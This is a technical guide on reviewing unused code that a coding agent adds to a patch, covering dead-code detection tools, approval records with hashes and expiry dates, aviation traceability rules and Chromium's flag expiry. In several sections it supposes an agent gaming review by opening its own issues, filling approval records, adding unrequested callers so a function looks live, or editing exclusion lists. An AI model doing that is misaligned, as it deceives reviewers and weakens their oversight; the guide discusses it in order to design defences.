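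One study looked for unnecessary code on the hypothesis that it is probably code that developers have stopped changing and that little else depends on. The researchers' tool ranked files on both measures and recommended the largest groups for deletion. Twenty-five developers from five projects reviewed 50 recommendations and agreed that 17 of them (34 percent) contained unnecessary code. They soon deleted the code in about 20 percent of the recommendations.

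Haas and colleagues compared this with UCDetector, a tool that reports Java classes with no references outside test code. Among 241 recommended classes, UCDetector reported 76 as dead, but developers considered only 24 of those unnecessary. The program loaded most of the other 52 while running, in ways that UCDetector couldn't detect. UCDetector also missed 38 classes that developers considered unnecessary. Some of these appeared to be in use because other unnecessary classes in the same group referred to them. Others could still run. A manual check found that 18 of the 62 unnecessary classes could still run, so even a perfect reachability tool would have missed them.

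This is much worse than DCF's 84 percent precision, but DCF's figure measures whether a method is dead, while Haas and colleagues asked developers whether they needed the class. Their 241 classes were also a selected group that their own tool had recommended for deletion.

Their tool works better on old code than on a function an agent added yesterday, because it relies partly on nobody having changed the code for a long time. Code alone rarely shows whether anyone needs it, so they suggest combining tools with human judgement, though they note that developers can be wrong too.

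### Calls that tools miss and references that aren't uses

Most of the false alarms in the study by Haas and colleagues came from connections outside the code that the tool analysed. Tools also make the opposite mistake of counting a reference as a use when it never leads to useful work.

**Reflection** lets a program find a function by name while it runs. Suppose the reporting service already contains these two lines:

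```python
handler = getattr(exports, "export_" + kind)
handler(dest)
```

If `kind` is `"archive"`, the program runs `export_archive()`, although no call in the source contains that name. A static tool would report the function as unused. The reviewer should find out where `kind` gets its value. If the value comes from a web request, the function could run as soon as the team merges the patch, so the team should review it as active code.

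**Plug-in registries** are lists that connect names to functions or classes. If the list is in a configuration file, a tool that reads only source code may report a working plug-in as unused. If the program builds the list in code, the tool counts the line that registers a function as a reference to it, even when nothing looks up that entry. Registration by itself isn't a use, so the reviewer needs to find the production request that selects the entry.

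In **dependency injection**, a framework creates objects when the program starts and passes them to the code that needs them. If a configuration file made the framework supply a `DiskChannel`, no line of `main()` would create one, and Rapid Type Analysis would wrongly leave out `DiskChannel.send()`. Haas and colleagues suggest including such files in the analysis, although this takes detailed knowledge of each system.

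**Public library interfaces** have callers in other people's programs. Developers of Jenkins, an automation server with thousands of plug-ins, rejected every recommendation from Haas and colleagues, partly because they couldn't know which outside code depended on theirs. A library team can treat its published functions as entry points, but then the tool will never report any of them as unused. The reporting service isn't a library, so its team has no reason to treat `export_archive()` as an entry point just because other files can import it.

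**Tests** are the most likely callers of an agent's unused function, since agents often write tests along with their code. According to its manual, Go's `deadcode` tool starts only from executable programs by default, and the `-test` option adds test programs. With that option, the tool no longer reports a function that only a test calls. A team can run the tool both ways, and any function reported only in the run without tests has a test but no production caller. Test coverage reports have the same weakness, because they show that a function ran but not that the product needs it. A team that removes the function should also remove its tests.

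A call can also be in a branch that never runs. Static tools usually count the call anyway, because they don't check whether the branch's condition can be true. *DCE-LLM* collected 62 patterns of unreachable code and tried them on existing tools. Vulture, a checker for Python, recognised one, and the Java development environment IntelliJ IDEA recognised 18. The paper's own detector, which combines two language models, did much better on individual files, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 94 percent. But the files came from programming competitions, and finding an unused function in a real service requires knowledge of the other files too.

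### Checking an agent's detector

Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026) describes a project in which a team asked an agent to build a tool for finding unused code. The agent researched the available tools and recommended commands, but didn't explain how to validate them. The team combined four static tools into a script. It turned out to miss unused private members, which are methods and fields that only their own class can use, and the team never fixed it.

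Microsoft now recommends collecting examples from the codebase first and using them to write a checklist. The checklist lists what the tool should not report (exclusions) and the kinds of dead code it must find (detection classes). Each detection class needs a verification case with a small example, the exact command to run and the expected result. An agent that can't produce such a case hasn't shown that its tools cover the class.

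For the reporting service, the cases might look like this. The private method and the configured plug-in follow Microsoft's examples, and the other rows cover problems described above:

| What the team plants | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A private method that nothing calls | Reported |
| Two functions that only call each other | Both reported |
| A production function that only a test calls | Reported |
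| A plug-in that the live configuration selects by name | Not reported |
| A function registered under a name that nothing requests | Listed for a person to check |

The pair of functions is a useful test because each refers to the other. Vulture, one of the four tools in Microsoft's project, looks for definitions without references, and a tool that works this way is likely to miss both functions. The guidance comes from one project and includes no accuracy figures, but a team can try these cases in an afternoon.

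The exclusions need more care when the agent is an untrusted generator, because each one hides code. Microsoft's list excludes test-only helpers, which makes sense for code in a test directory, but a loosely worded exclusion could also cover `export_archive()` when only a test calls it. The list also excludes code behind feature flags that can be enabled in production, which would have covered Knight Capital's Power Peg. The team shouldn't delete such code straight away, but should still list it somewhere. A person should approve each exclusion, and the agent should not be able to change the list in the same patch that adds a function.

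### A definition of use

A team could define a function as in use if a production entry point leads to a call to it, the team has seen that call run in production, and the call serves the purpose named when the team approved the function.

If code counts as used only when there is a path to it from a production entry point, calls from tests or from other unused functions are not enough. For example, if `export_archive()` is unused and is the only caller of `pack_reports()`, then `pack_reports()` is unused too. A mention in a comment or an entry in a registry that nothing requests isn't enough either. When static tools can't follow a call, the team can instead accept a call chain recorded in production.

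If a call counts as a use only when someone has seen it execute, calls behind a switched-off flag and calls in branches that never run don't count. Loading a file doesn't count as using the functions in it either. This condition is too strict for some necessary code, since a yearly job may not have run yet and an error handler may never run. The team should record such code as exceptions, with reasons, and run it deliberately where it can, instead of weakening the definition for other code.

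If a rule requires code to be used for its named purpose, a call from unrelated code doesn't count as a use. Suppose the team approved `export_archive()` for scheduled backups, and a later patch calls it from a button that sends a customer's reports to an outside address. Every tool described above would treat the function as live, because it is reachable and people are running it. But the team approved it for a different destination and different users, so the approval doesn't cover the new caller. To catch this, the team needs to know which code called the function as well as whether it ran. It can log the caller the first time the function runs in production, and a person can then compare that caller with the approval record.

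## Refusing unused code or approving it for a named later use

A reviewer who learns that nothing calls `export_archive()` can refuse the function until a caller exists, ask for the function and its caller in one series of patches, or approve the function alone and record its intended use. Refusal is the best default for an agent's code, mainly because the agent can write the function again in minutes. The other options make sense when waiting would delay real work.

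### Refusing until a caller exists

Linux kernel developers generally refuse code that has no "user", meaning other code that calls it. *Contributing*, Rust for Linux's guide to adding Rust code, explains that the user must be in-tree (part of the kernel's own source), so a module maintained elsewhere doesn't count.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Getting the code right* applies the same thinking to something as small as a function argument that every caller sets to zero. Somebody might keep the argument in case a later caller needs the flexibility, but by then the code behind it has probably broken unnoticed because it never ran, or it doesn't fit the new need. The document advises against adding such arguments. Unused code also makes work for other people, because a kernel developer who changes an internal interface generally has to fix everything in the tree that the change breaks,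 and that would include functions nobody calls.

These guides describe a norm and don't measure its effects. The best-known account of the costs comes from the software writer Martin Fowler. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, defends a slogan from the agile method Extreme Programming, "You Aren't Gonna Need It". He imagines an insurer whose developers are adding storm risks to their pricing software and know that they will need piracy risks in six months. Piracy pricing would take two months to build, so they could build it now or start in four months. Fowler argues for waiting, because building early has up to four costs:

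| Cost | In Fowler's example | For `export_archive()` |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The team wastes two months' work if the piracy risk disappears | Minutes of generation, plus the reviewer's time |
| Delay | Storm insurance starts earning money two months later | Small, unless reviews are already holding up other patches |
| Carry | The extra complexity might add two weeks to the next component | Anyone who changes how reports leave the system has to read it |
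| Repair | The team has learned better ways to build it by the time it needs it | Someone has to notice that the old version no longer fits |

Building code early delays other work and leaves a team with more code to maintain, even if the team predicted its needs correctly. Fowler also puts the chance that a team is building an unnecessary feature at two thirds or more. He bases this on work by Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, who found that only a third of the features they studied improved the measures they were designed to improve. Fowler's figure is a poor estimate of how often a helper written for later use is never called, because Microsoft had deployed those features and people can use a feature that doesn't improve any measure.

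Fowler admits that waiting sometimes leaves a team with a change that takes much more work than it would have earlier. He thinks this is rare and that people remember these cases more easily than the ones where waiting saved work, but he gives no count of either.

In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Kent Beck argues that the slogan still applies now that coding agents have made code much cheaper to write. Beck coined the phrase, but he says that a model generated the main part of the post, so his authority doesn't add much to it. The post gives two reasons for waiting and claims that cheap code weakens neither. A team that builds early gives up the option of building the right thing once it knows more, and it also pays for the code before getting any return. The first reason does seem to hold, since the reporting team may not know yet whether its backups will go to a disk or to a storage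 service. The second gets weaker, because a few minutes of generation costs very little. The post also points out that people understand generated code less well because they didn't write it, and this probably matters more here than either reason.

Cheap generation also removes most of the benefit of building early. If the team refuses `export_archive()` in June and needs it in August, an agent can write it then, with the real backup job to work from. Approving a function early is worthwhile only if

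$$pS > A + K$$

$p$ is the chance that the planned caller arrives and the function still suits it, $S$ is what the team saves by having the function ready, $A$ is the effort of checking and recording the approval, and $K$ is the effort of keeping the code until then. Suppose the checks take 20 minutes and a ready-made function saves 10 minutes in August. In the earlier calculation, a matching issue gave an 83 percent chance that a plan existed. Even if every such plan led to a caller, the expected saving would be about 8 minutes, less than the time spent on the checks. Approval doesn't remove the need for a review in August either, because someone should read the function again together with its first caller. Approval makes sense only if $S$ is large, for example because colleagues are waiting for the function or because writing it later would be too late.

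The reviewer can refuse `export_archive()` and still accept the date fix, which the agent can resubmit alone. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* asks contributors not to mix different types of change in one patch, because reviewers may pass over the whole patch and miss an important fix. If someone already wants archive export, the reviewer can link to the refused code in that person's issue, so that whoever builds the backups can look at it.

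### Accepting the function and its caller together

If work on the backups is about to start, the reviewer can ask for the whole feature as one series of patches. The reviewer can then see where the archive goes, which reports it contains and how often the job runs, none of which could be seen from `export_archive()` alone.

The order of the patches affects how easily a developer can trace a bug. Suppose an agent submits four patches, which add `pack_reports()`, then `DiskChannel`, then `export_archive()`, and finally a scheduled job that calls `export_archive()`. A bug in `pack_reports()` drops the last report from each archive, but nobody sees a failure until the fourth patch starts the job. A developer looking for the cause might use `git bisect`, which does a binary search through the history for the first patch where the failure appears. The search ends at the fourth patch, which only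 schedules the job and makes the call, although the bug is in the first.

The Linux kernel documentation warns about this and advises making new code active in the patch that adds it whenever possible. For the backups, the first patch could add a scheduled job that saves a single report to disk. The second could extend the job to all reports, and the third could pack them into one file. A reviewer can then run what each patch adds, and searching through the patches for a bug leads close to the faulty code.

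The caller needs a reason too. If an agent learns that reviewers refuse functions without callers, it may add a menu item or command-line option that nobody requested, and a call-graph tool will count the function as live. So the reviewer should start from the production entry point at the top of the series and ask who requested that behaviour. A caller that exists only in a test or behind a switched-off flag doesn't meet the team's definition of use.

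The team should also decide what happens if it merges only part of the series. Kernel developers expect partial merges, which is one reason they want the kernel to build and run after every patch. If the team merges the first three patches in the original order and then postpones the job, it has accepted three pieces of unused code without deciding to. It can avoid this by merging the whole series at once or by requiring an approval record for any code left without a caller.

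### Work that needs code before its callers

Some projects, most clearly public libraries, can't wait for a caller before accepting code, because their callers are in other people's programs. The kernel's rule on outside modules would make most libraries impossible. A library team can accept an outside user's request as the named use, but it should be slower to approve a public function than an internal one. The Linux kernel documentation lets developers change internal interfaces at any time, but requires them to support an interface for outside programs indefinitely once they have released it. An approval that ends in September does little good if other people's programs started calling the function in August. The team could keep the function private, or publish it as experimental, until the person who asked for it has tried it.

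Software that the team can't update later is another exception. On his weblog, Willison lists a kill switch for mobile apps among the things that are probably worth building early. The switch lets developers make old versions of an app show a screen telling people to upgrade. Ideally they never need it, but if they do, it is too late to ask an agent to write it, because the old versions are already on people's phones.

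Staged migrations need unused code for a short time. Suppose the reporting service runs on eight servers. The team might install a new storage function on all eight, confirm that they match, and only then merge the patch that calls it. The function has no caller for a few days, but this is safer than calling it while one server still has the old version, as Knight Capital did.

People who work in parallel may also want one part before another is ready. Often they can use a shared branch, a separate copy of the code where they combine unfinished work. Rust for Linux suggests something like this for early review, where contributors can base a patch series on a branch elsewhere that contains the patches it depends on. This keeps unused functions out of the main codebase. But branches get harder to merge as the main code changes, so for work that takes months, approving the unused code may be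 less trouble.

Kernel developers had to make exceptions to their rules for Rust. Drivers written in Rust need abstractions, which are Rust interfaces to the kernel's existing C code. Rust for Linux's *Rust reference drivers* describes a deadlock in which outside developers wait for the abstractions before they write a driver, while maintainers can't merge the abstractions until somebody has written a driver that uses them. A maintainer also couldn't rewrite a familiar C driver in Rust, because another rule forbids duplicate drivers.

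The project found two ways around this. Maintainers may add a Rust version of an existing driver, called a reference driver, which gives the abstractions a first caller. The first reference driver, for a family of Asix network chips, entered version 6.8 of the kernel with the same features as its C counterpart. Contributors may also merge some abstractions before the drivers, as long as the developers have agreed on in-tree drivers that will use them. This second exception is close to approval for a named later use. Under the guide, contributors should not use this exception to justify interfaces without such an agreement.

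There is a little evidence on how such plans turn out. In a February 2025 talk, *Rust for Linux*, Ojeda (2025) named Rust drivers whose developers were aiming for the main kernel, including Android's Binder, the Nova graphics driver, a driver for Apple graphics chips and one for NVMe storage. That December, the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Rust for Linux* (2025) listed Binder and Nova among the Rust code in the main kernel, but not the Apple or NVMe drivers. Four drivers are far too few for a rate, the other two may still be merged, and all four were whole drivers rather than helper functions with no caller yet. But they had names and developers working in public, and half were still not in the main kernel ten months later, so a real plan is not enough reason to approve code without a date.

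### Dead code, deactivated code and traceability in aviation

DO-178C formally lets aircraft developers keep code that doesn't run if it is there on purpose. The standard calls this deactivated code, to distinguish it from dead code. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), which compares the standard with its previous edition, explains that the new definition makes the purpose explicit by requiring deactivated code to be traceable to requirements. Developers have to identify it while planning the project, design a mechanism that prevents accidental activation, and develop it like the rest of the code.

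DO-178C allows lighter verification for deactivated code that no configuration will ever run. That allowance wouldn't suit `export_archive()`, because the only argument for keeping it is that something will run it.

Tracing here means keeping documented links between requirements and code in both directions. Reviewers can follow the links down from requirements to code to confirm that the developers built everything required, and back up from code to requirements to see whether they built anything else. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the verification company Rapita Systems, explains that all source code must trace to a low-level requirement, and through it to the system requirements. The agent's patch would pass the downward check because it includes the requested date fix, but `export_archive()` would fail the upward check.

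The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US aviation regulator's own engineers, notes that reviewers already checked both directions before DO-178C spelled this out. It also says that the new definition of deactivated code corrects "numerous misconceptions", and that the definition of dead code now lists exceptions that people often mistake for dead code. If aviation specialists misunderstood these terms, a reporting team that borrows them should write down its definitions.

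A developer could still write a requirement to fit code that already exists. DO-178C partly guards against this with its rules on derived requirements. A derived requirement specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements call for, and developers must give the reason for it and pass it to the people responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety. A team with a coding agent can do something similar by letting the agent propose an issue but treating it as a plan only after someone not involved in the patch has adopted it.

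Tests and past performance don't supply what's missing either. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that only tests based on requirements count toward code coverage, so a test that an agent derived from a function it wrote wouldn't count. Developers who rely on a system's service history also have to consider whether parts of the code were inactive during that time. A reporting service that has run for a year without faults provides no evidence about a function it never called.

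Full traceability would be too much work for most reporting services. But if a team approves a few functions before any code calls them, it can still link each one to a requirement and protect it against accidental activation.

### The approval record for export_archive()

Suppose a colleague, H. Brandt, opened issue REP-412 on 11 May 2026, asking for a nightly archive of stored reports. The agent started its date-formatting task on 9 June. Brandt plans to build the backup job between July and September, and a second developer has already begun a restore tool that needs real archives to test against. That gives the team a reason not to wait. The approval record could look like this, with the hash shortened:

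```yaml
id: UNUSED-7
code:
  - exports.export_archive
  - exports.pack_reports
  - channels.DiskChannel
sha256: 5b0e...c41d
named_use:
  issue: REP-412
  caller: nightly_backup.run
owner: h.brandt
approved: 2026-06-10
approved_by: p.nowak
expires: 2026-09-30
permissions:
  read: report store
  write: /srv/backups/reports
  network: none
build_fails_unless:
  hash: matches
  issue: open
  production_callers: none, or nightly_backup.run only
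  today: on or before expires
```

The `code` field lists individual functions and classes, because an entry for the whole file would also cover anything the agent added to that file later. It has three entries because `export_archive()` depends on two other pieces of code that nothing else uses. If the record listed only `export_archive()`, the agent could edit `pack_reports()` to change what goes into the archive, and the approval would still appear valid.

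The `sha256` field contains a hash, a short string that is computed from the code and, in practice, changes whenever the code does. The simplest method is to hash the source text of the listed definitions in order, but then a formatting tool that moves a line break would void the approval. Hashing the parsed structure of the code avoids this because that structure leaves out layout and comments. Either way, the hash should include any decorators (wrappers written above a Python function) and any constants the code reads, since both can change what a function does without changing its body.

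The hash leaves out `deliver()`, which `export_archive()` also calls. The e-mail reports use `deliver()` too, so the team will change it for unrelated reasons, and voiding the approval each time would be a nuisance. But a change to `deliver()` could then break `export_archive()` without voiding the approval, much as moving a counter for another application broke Power Peg at Knight. The team can reduce this risk by running the `export_archive()` tests on every patch for as long as it keeps the function.

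`named_use` contains an issue, which gives the reason for the function, and a planned caller, which the build can enforce. The Linux kernel documentation's *Symbol Namespaces* describes a working model for this, a macro called `EXPORT_SYMBOL_FOR_MODULES` that makes a function available only to listed modules. In its example, only modules named `kvm` or starting with `kvm-` can use `preempt_notifier_inc`. The kernel's ordinary namespaces are a much weaker control because, unlike module lists, they let any module import them by adding a line, which a script can do automatically.

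Python has no equivalent, so the reporting team's build would have to compare the call graph with the record. This check would miss calls made through reflection, as any such check does. The record should also name a single function rather than a pattern like `kvm-*`, which will match modules that nobody has written yet.

The `owner` is the person who expects to write the caller or who will answer for the plan. The owner shouldn't be the agent, and preferably isn't the approver either. `expires` has to be a calendar date. How far ahead to set it is a separate decision, and 30 September is used here because it ends the quarter in the agent's claim.

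The `permissions` field lists what the code needs to access. The field doesn't restrict the code, so the team has to enforce the list separately. It can run the function's tests in a sandbox that provides only the report store and the backup directory, with no network. If the function fails because it tried to open a connection, either the record is wrong or the function is doing something it shouldn't.

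`build_fails_unless` lists the conditions the build tests on every patch. Each is either met or not, so nobody has to judge whether the backup plan is "still relevant". The condition on callers works like the protection mechanism that DO-178C requires for deactivated code. If a patch adds a button that calls `export_archive()`, the build fails, even though the function hasn't changed. Once `nightly_backup.run` exists and the function is in use for backups, the team can delete the record.

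### A record to reject

Here is another record for the same function:

```yaml
code: exports.py
named_use: scheduled backups next quarter
issue: REP-455
owner: platform-team
expires: when backups ship
permissions: as required
build_fails_unless: function is used
```

The record looks organised and has an issue number, but the number adds nothing to the sentence above it if the agent itself opened REP-455 on 9 June with the title "Improve backups". The record has no hash, so it covers whatever `exports.py` contains in the future. Because it names a team, each member can assume that another agreed to the plan, and the reviewer has no particular person to ask.

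The expiry is worse than having none because it looks like a limit, but if the team drops the backups, they never ship and the permission never ends. "As required" allows the code to do anything it already does. A test would satisfy "function is used" today, and so would the button that sends reports to an outside address.

The reviewer shouldn't guess the record's missing values. If Brandt's issue exists, whoever wants the function can cite it and fill in the rest. If nobody can, the function has no named later use and the reviewer should refuse it.

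### Checking a record before approving it

A complete record can still be wrong, because an agent can fill in every field as easily as it wrote the original sentence about backups. The reviewer has to check the fields against sources outside the patch.

**The issue predates the agent's task.** The reviewer should compare the issue's creation date in the tracker with the time the agent started work, rather than with the submission date, because an agent can open an issue halfway through a session. The reviewer should also check when the relevant text was added. For example, somebody might open "Backups?" in May and add "export stored reports as a single file" only on 10 June. Most trackers keep an edit history, so the reviewer can read the issue as it stood on 8 June.

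**The generator could not have created or edited the issue.** The issue author's name doesn't prove this, because agents often run under a developer's account. The agent should have its own account with read-only access to the tracker. Even then, it may be able to change an issue indirectly. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some trackers close an issue automatically when a commit carries a `Closes:` tag, so an agent that writes this tag in a patch description can close an issue it has no permission to edit. The team can turn this feature off for the agent's patches or ignore status changes that come from them. The agent must also be unable to change the approval records, so a person should have to approve any patch that touches them.

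**The owner confirms the plan.** Brandt's name in the record doesn't show that Brandt agreed to anything. Kernel contributors generally need a person's explicit permission before naming them in a patch, except in a `Cc:` tag. Brandt should confirm from an account that the agent can't use. It also helps to ask what the backup job will need and when work on it will start, because people easily say yes to "do we still need this?", especially when keeping the function takes them no effort. If Brandt replies that the backups will go straight to a storage service, the plan is real but `export_archive()` is the wrong function for it.

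**The code does no more than the named use requires.** As submitted, `export_archive()` writes to any destination the caller chooses, but nightly backups need only one directory. The reviewer should have the agent change the function to refuse any path outside `/srv/backups/reports`, then compute the hash from the changed version. If REP-412 covers only monthly reports, `pack_reports()` shouldn't read other reports. The agent should also remove extra options and arguments, for the reason the kernel developers give about the argument that is always zero. This check takes the most judgement, but it reduces the harm if the plan turns out to be false, because a later caller can do less with the function.

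**Any edit to the code voids the approval.** The build recomputes the code's hash on every patch, and if the hash has changed, the build fails until a person approves the new version. The reviewer can compare the new code with the approved code and repeat the previous check without investigating the issue's history again. Some of these failures will come from harmless edits, such as a rename across the whole codebase. But an agent that edits a function nobody calls has usually either strayed outside its task or started preparing code that will call the function, and the team will want to know in either case.

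These checks show that someone has a plan and that the function fits it. Brandt may still change jobs in July, or the team may buy a backup product, so the approval needs its end date even if every check passes.

### To-do comments with an issue or a date

Many teams already have a lighter version of this record, a comment next to the code:

```python
# TODO(REP-412, 2026-09-30): call this from the nightly backup job
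def export_archive(dest):
    ...
```

A linter, a tool that checks source code for mistakes and style problems, can reject to-do comments that lack an issue number. Some tools also make the build fail after the date in a comment, or look up the issue and report the comment once the issue is closed. These checks take little effort and are useful for reminders that colleagues write to themselves. They work less well for an agent's code because the agent writes the comment.

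A tool that only looks for an issue number will accept both REP-455 and REP-412. A tool that looks up the issue can confirm that it exists and is open, but not that it describes this function or was opened before the agent started. Neither tool contacts the owner. The comment also isn't tied to the function's content, so the agent can rewrite the body of `export_archive()` and leave the comment unchanged.

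An expiry date in a comment is easy to extend or remove by accident. Any patch that touches the file can change `2026-09-30` to `2027-09-30`, and a reviewer reading a date-formatting fix may not notice. If someone deletes the comment, the linter has nothing to check, and the function stays in the program with no time limit. The build should instead start from the list of unused functions and fail if any of them lacks a valid approval record, so that deleting a record causes a failure.

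A closed issue is also ambiguous, because the team may have finished the backups, abandoned them, or merged a patch whose description closed the issue automatically. A to-do tool will report the comment in all these cases. Someone then has to find out whether anything calls `export_archive()`, but the easiest way to clear the warning is to delete the comment.

The comment still helps human readers. The Linux kernel documentation asks for a comment wherever somebody might mistakenly clean up the code. One line is enough, such as "Nothing calls this yet; see UNUSED-7". The issue and the date stay in the record, where the agent can't edit them.

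## Setting the expiry date and deciding renewals

The approval for `export_archive()` expires on 30 September 2026 only because the agent mentioned next quarter in its claim. To choose a better date, a team needs to know how long unused code usually goes uncalled before something needs it, and the consequences of removing it too early or keeping it too long. The team also needs a rule for deciding renewals, because somebody will probably ask for more time when the date arrives.

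### How long unused code waits

The closest data come from 23 open-source Java desktop applications. Researchers ran the detection tool DCF on the versions that would build, out of 1,587 commits (saved changes), to follow each dead method until developers removed or called it, or the project's history ended. In the median application, 96 percent of the dead methods had been dead since their creation. So most of them resemble `export_archive()`, which has never had a caller, more than Power Peg, which Knight Capital used for years.

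Developers rarely put these methods to use. In 13 of the applications they eventually called at most 14 percent of them, and in seven of those they called none. But in four applications they called more than half. The researchers suspect that developers there wrote methods ahead of time and added the callers in the following commits. In three of the four, the number of dead methods peaked at the start of the project. A team building a new program will probably end up calling more of its unused functions than a team maintaining an old one.

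The methods that gained a caller also tended to gain it early. Fifteen applications had enough data to compare these methods with the ones developers removed. In five, the removed methods had been dead for significantly longer, and the other ten showed no significant difference. This suggests that a function becomes less likely to gain a caller the longer it goes unused, but the evidence is weak. Some of the applications were tiny (one had nine dead methods in its whole history), and the researchers measured time in commits, not days. DCF also misses most calls made through reflection, so some of the "dead" methods were probably in use.

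Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, measured how soon new functions and classes were removed. Only 7.3 percent of the 7,338 written by agents were removed during the study, against 4.1 percent of the 8,089 written by people. Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. These medians do not show that agents' unused code is usually removed within a week, because they leave out everything that stayed and cover removed functions and classes whether or not anything called them. The agents' pull requests came from a period of about eight months, so the study could not have found removals after a year or two.

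Pham and Ghaleb think agents' code disappears sooner because agents work more on documentation and tests, which change quickly. In their example, a function from a documentation patch was gone two days later. For a sunset rule, the 93 percent that stayed matters more than the 3 days. If nobody removes an agent's function in its first week, it may well stay until something forces a decision.

Feature flags show how long code can last when its developers meant it to be temporary. They are only an indirect guide to unused code, since code behind a flag already has a caller. In 12 open-source Python projects, developers removed 75 percent of the flag code within 49 weeks. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) covers two much larger systems: Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for software development. The median lifespan was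 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 days in GitLab. Both medians come from a survival analysis, which includes flags still in the code even though their final lifespans are not yet known. Leaving those flags out would make lifespans look shorter than they are.

The two projects' medians look closer in release cycles than in days. Tërnava puts both at about six cycles. For Kubernetes, that implies a cycle of roughly 120 days. With the quarterly cycle the paper describes, the Kubernetes median would be about eight cycles. Either way, a 90-day limit might cover several releases in one project and less than one in another, so a team should check a proposed date against its own release calendar.

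A written limit doesn't seem to be enough to shorten these lifespans. GitLab's development guide allows two months for the most common type of flag, and a GitLab design document allows four months for flags on unfinished work. The median lifespan across all types was still about six months. Some flags may predate the limits, and other types may stay longer, so the median doesn't measure how often developers break the rule. But 25 of GitLab's current flags had already lasted longer than any flag the project had removed.

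### Working out the date

Let $p$ be the share of approved helpers that ever gain their caller, and let $F(t)$ be the share of those that have gained it by day $t$. By day $t$, a share $pF(t)$ of all approved helpers is in use, so $1 - pF(t)$ is still waiting. A further $p(F(t+30) - F(t))$ will gain a caller during the next 30 days. For a helper that is still waiting on day $t$, the chance of gaining a caller in the next 30 days is therefore

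$$h(t) = \frac{p\,\bigl(F(t+30) - F(t)\bigr)}{1 - pF(t)}$$

If the team removes the helper and then needs it, someone has to restore it, at a cost $R$. Keeping it for another 30 days has a cost $K$, which includes the risk. The team should keep the helper as long as

$$h(t)\,R > K, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad h(t) > K/R$$

Here is an example with invented values. Suppose 30 percent of approved helpers ever gain their caller. Of those, 60 percent do so by day 30, 80 percent by day 60 and 90 percent by day 90. Restoring a helper takes 60 minutes, and keeping one for 30 days costs 3 minutes, so the threshold is 3/60, or 5 percent. For 1,000 approved helpers:

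| Day | Still waiting | Gain a caller in the next 30 days | Chance for each | Minutes saved by keeping them all | Minutes spent keeping them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 10,800 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 820 | 60 | 7.3% | 3,600 | 2,460 |
| 60 | 760 | 30 | 3.9% | 1,800 | 2,280 |

At day 30 the chance is still above 5 percent, so the team keeps the code, but by day 60 it has fallen below 5 percent and the team removes it. Sixty of the 760 helpers that the team removes that day would eventually have gained a caller. Those removals are mistakes in hindsight, but each means only an hour of extra work, and nobody could have identified the 60 in advance.

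The best expiry date isn't very sensitive to $p$. With the other values unchanged, it is day 60 for any $p$ between about 22 and 36 percent. At 14 percent, the top of the range in most of the Java applications, the code should be deleted at day 30. At 50 percent, it should be kept past day 60.

The time estimates matter more. If an agent could write the function again in 10 minutes, the threshold would be 30 percent. That is higher than the 18 percent chance on day 0, so the team shouldn't have approved the function, which agrees with the earlier case for refusing by default.

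Risk can easily be the largest part of $K$. Suppose a dormant helper has one chance in 1,000 per month of causing an incident that takes 100 hours to clear up. That adds an expected 6 minutes a month, which raises $K$ to 9 minutes and the threshold to 15 percent, so the code should expire at day 30. A helper that can send customer reports outside the company should therefore expire sooner than one that formats a date, even if both are equally likely to be used.

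The rule covers only the next 30 days, so it can give the wrong result when a plan has a later date. Suppose a helper has an 80 percent chance of gaining its caller, but nobody will start on the caller for two months, and half of that chance falls between day 60 and day 90. The chance for the first 30 days is zero, so the team would remove the helper at once under the rule. Over the full 90 days the chance is 40 percent, so keeping the helper would save an expected 24 minutes and take 9 minutes of upkeep. For a dated plan, the team should compare the expected saving with the upkeep over the whole period up to the planned date, and start the 30-day checks only after that date. H. Brandt, who owns the backup plan, expects to build the job between July and September. The first approval could reasonably end on 30 September, although that leaves no slack if the job arrives in the last week.

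A team can estimate $p$ and $F$ from its own approval records. Recent approvals haven't had time to succeed, so counting them as failures makes $p$ too low. A survival analysis like the one for the flags avoids this. The expiry rule also biases the records. If the team removes everything at day 60, it will never see a helper gain a caller at day 100, and it may wrongly conclude that nobody needs old helpers. The team can correct for this by logging each time someone restores or rewrites a function that it had removed. Until it has a few dozen records, the team should probably use a default such as 60 days for undated uses and revise it later.

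### How Chromium's flags expire

Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, puts expiry dates on two kinds of code and renews them in very different ways. One kind is the experimental settings, called flags, that users can switch on at `chrome://flags`. *Chrome Flag Ownership*, by two developers with the usernames ellyjones and avi, explains that the project introduced the dates because the page had about 600 entries, many of them obsolete. An obsolete flag often kept developers from removing old code, because users could still reach that code by changing the setting, even if nobody did.

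Under the new system, every flag needed an owner and an expiry date. Existing flags got about six months. After that, a flag without an owner would disappear from the page, and the browser would always use the flag's default value.

Chromium gives these dates as milestones, the browser's major version numbers. *Chromium Flag Expiry* (ellyjones and avi) describes a grace period of two milestones. For example, a flag with an expiry of 105 works normally in version 105. It has expired in versions 106 and 107, but a user can bring it back with a temporary setting. From version 108 on, the user can no longer bring it back.

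The grace period gives people who rely on a flag a chance to notice and object. An unused function has no users, so a grace period would help much less. Warning the owner before the expiry date is more useful, since the owner is most likely to know whether anyone is writing the code that will call the function.

Some flags never expire, mostly debugging controls such as one that makes the browser ignore its list of faulty graphics hardware. In *Chromium Flag Ownership*, ellyjones and avi write that the team in charge of flags will probably approve a permanent flag only if its owners regularly ask users or developers to change it, have done so for at least six months, and don't plan to stop soon. The owners must also write down the reason. A new flag can't start out as permanent because it has no six-month record.

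Chromium (2019) keeps the permitted exemptions in a separate file that the flags team controls, so the file with the ordinary dates can stay open to everyone. An automatic test fails if a flag without an exemption has no expiry. This design is worth copying because a developer can't create a permanent exemption in the open file.

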